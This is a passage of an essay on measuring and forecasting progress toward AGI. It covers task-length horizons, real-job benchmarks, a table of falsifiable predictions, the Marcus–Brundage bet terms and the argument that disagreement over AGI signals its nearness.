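Task length is the best-known outside check on the pace of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also explains why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do a professional's day of work. The human times come from people new to the project, most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can usually score the results. Real jobs are messier and involve other people. When METR judged work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially.

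*METR Time Horizons*, a post that estimates that time horizons grow tenfold a year, predicted horizons of about six months by early 2028 and guessed that this would roughly double the speed of AI companies' research. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had already doubled in speed by October 2026. Either progress was faster than the post predicted, or research can double in speed with horizons much shorter than six months.

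Forecasts failed more clearly on tasks that a model has to solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon for these tasks could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by 2030. That September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved almost everything in the test, but the model clearly beat the 2028 forecast and may have reached the one for 2030. This is better evidence of a break in the trend than a steep graph, because the researchers made their prediction in advance.

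Paid work is a harder test and closer to what most people want to know. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that leading systems completed only about one in four tasks that researchers at UC Berkeley had collected from working professionals. Astra scored higher on similar tests in September but still left a lot undone. A better measure than these tests would be to have an AI system do a random sample of jobs that clients had posted online, without help, and count how many results the clients would pay for.

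Individuals can run a small version of this test on their own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tried AI on parts of his job and recorded when he expected it to succeed. When Claude Code tried to reproduce an interactive economic model, its version ran but had too many errors to use. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. Results from one person's job prove little, but he can tell whether he would use the output, and that judgment doesn't depend on a definition of AGI.

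There is less evidence about learning that lasts for months. Kapoor and Narayanan called learning on the fly an open research problem in 2025, and Astra still lost whatever it learned when a session ended unless software saved it as notes. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the remaining gaps, while many late observers think memory needs a new idea. A company could test for lasting learning by giving an AI system and a new employee the same job for six months and counting how often a manager had to correct each for repeating a mistake. It shouldn't matter whether the system remembers through notes or changes to the model itself, as long as it stops repeating mistakes after being corrected.

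### Predictions that either side could fail

These measures become much more useful if observers commit to predictions beforehand. The table gives predictions for the end of 2027 that would fit each of the two outlooks, with illustrative numbers.

| Measure | Early observer predicts | Late observer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of research in a repeat of METR's audit | Over four times the 2024–25 rate and still rising | Under two and a half times, or slowing down |
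| Messy projects that take a skilled person a month | AI finishes at least half | AI finishes under 10% |
| Random sample of paid remote jobs, done unaided | Clients accept over 80% | Clients accept under 40% |
| Repeated mistakes after six months in one job | No more than a new employee makes | Several times as many |
| Weakest score in a profile of ten mental abilities | Over 80% | Under 40% |

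If clients accepted 30% of the jobs, the early observer would have to explain why such fast progress on tests had produced so little usable work. If they accepted 90%, the late observer would have to explain why the ingredient they thought was missing had not mattered. At 60%, neither would have much to explain. Suppose the early observer had predicted a 60% chance of a result over 80%, and the late observer a 5% chance. A result over 80% would then favour the early observer's outlook by 12 to 1, far more than another excellent benchmark score would.

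Some late observers would disagree with parts of the right-hand column. Someone who expects AI to keep beating tests but doubts that tests reflect real work might predict rapid growth in task length and still expect clients to reject most of the work AI produces. The table would then distinguish that person from sceptics who think the technology itself is stalling.

Observers who expect AGI late have more to explain at present. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. One late forecast, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, cited poor scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests, which newer models have since nearly solved. The forecast could still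 come true, but it needs other evidence.

### Bets and their wording

Some observers have made commitments of this kind. In May 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. Marcus proposed five tasks, including understanding a film, understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and said Musk would win if AI could do three of them by the end of 2029. Musk didn't take the bet.

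*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he loses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident for the bet to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

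No task will have an official status until the judges rule. The table shows the evidence so far and the questions the wording does not settle.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Open: how should judges test a sense of humour? |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Open: how many errors may a reliable reader make? |
| Write short biographies of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Doubtful: Astra's hallucination rate on one knowledge test was 51% |
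| Master almost any new video game within hours | Promising: Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, but those games are small |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open: does one invented case in many briefs count as failure? |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Open: who can show that a long program has no bugs? |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | Open: a matter of literary judgment |
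| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Open: also a matter of taste |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | Arguable: Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together with a mathematician |
| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | Promising: the Riemann proof has such a version, but the test needs 20 successes out of 20 |

Marcus and Brundage describe four tasks as within reach of an ordinary adult, two as expert work and four as close to the limits of human ability. Brundage therefore needs at least two from the hardest group to win. If the proofs count as one of those two, he will still need a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. The Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough to count as a great discovery, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics is science and how much the mathematician contributed.

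The bet is also a lopsided test of AGI. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but six or seven wouldn't be strong evidence against it. A commenter on their post points out that few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, and that Marcus probably got a good deal. Brundage would lose his $20,000 even if an AI did all the ordinary and expert tasks on the list but none of the others.

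Marcus and Brundage tried to prevent arguments by giving the judges broad discretion and setting a rough budget of $1 million in computing and ten weeks of human work per task. They have also clarified the terms for biographies and narrowed the mathematics task to papers that rely on existing libraries of formal proofs. These changes are sensible, but where the wording is still disputed, the judges have to settle what it means instead of the bettors.

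Other predictions show that wording affects how easily a forecast can be graded. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to evaluate. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet that a system of his would reach AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as matching his own ability to prove theorems in a proof assistant. That definition is eccentric, but it allowed the prediction to be graded in one word.

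Even a specific prediction can be hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's prediction that AI would make a complete game from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models he consulted judged that this had probably happened, because some games on sale were advertised as almost entirely AI-made. He suspected that people had done more of the work than the advertising claimed, but he also thought a system with a good harness could meet his strict criteria. The prediction hadn't specified whether such a game had to exist or only had to be possible.

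The writer Freddie deBoer avoided the word AGI altogether when he proposed a three-year bet on economic outcomes in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026). The terms, as given in *zeshen's Shortform*, include a college wage premium of at least 30% and a top 1% income share below 35%. Government statistics can settle these fairly well, but they measure economic upheaval rather than AI's ability. zeshen backs deBoer on all but one of the terms, yet expects models to beat benchmarks faster than even the optimists predict. A win for deBoer would therefore support Kapoor and Narayanan's view of how slowly technology spreads, but show rather little about what AI could do.

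### Whether disagreement is a sign that AGI is near

Some people think the disagreement over whether AGI is here is evidence that it is near. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* argues that people now disagree because AI has come close enough for the differences between definitions to matter. It compares AGI to a trip to New York. Travellers agree on the destination while they are far away, and discover only as they arrive that one meant Brooklyn and another a particular theatre on Broadway.

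A commenter uses Bayes' rule to show how much a dispute about AGI should raise the probability that AGI has arrived, starting from a prior of 10%. If such a dispute were ten times as likely with AGI as without it, the probability would rise to 53%. If it were only 1.25 times as likely, the probability would rise to 12%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how often people would argue about AGI if it hadn't arrived.

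Observers with different expectations of AGI would probably argue quite often. Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI in April 2025, months before GPT-5 scored 57% under a definition that requires 100%. Companies trying to sell products and critics trying to refute claims can also prolong a dispute, regardless of what the technology does. Another commenter observes that people disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, but their disagreement is little evidence that it will happen soon.

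The New York comparison is partly right. Almost nobody argued about whether a chess computer was AGI, and the argument became serious only when models could do a wide range of things. So the dispute is good evidence that AI has met the loosest definitions. But definitions of AGI may be much further apart than Brooklyn and Broadway, which are a short train ride from each other. One of the post's critics uses the term for AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures that would collect a star's energy. Even a heated argument about Astra isn't evidence of how long that would take.
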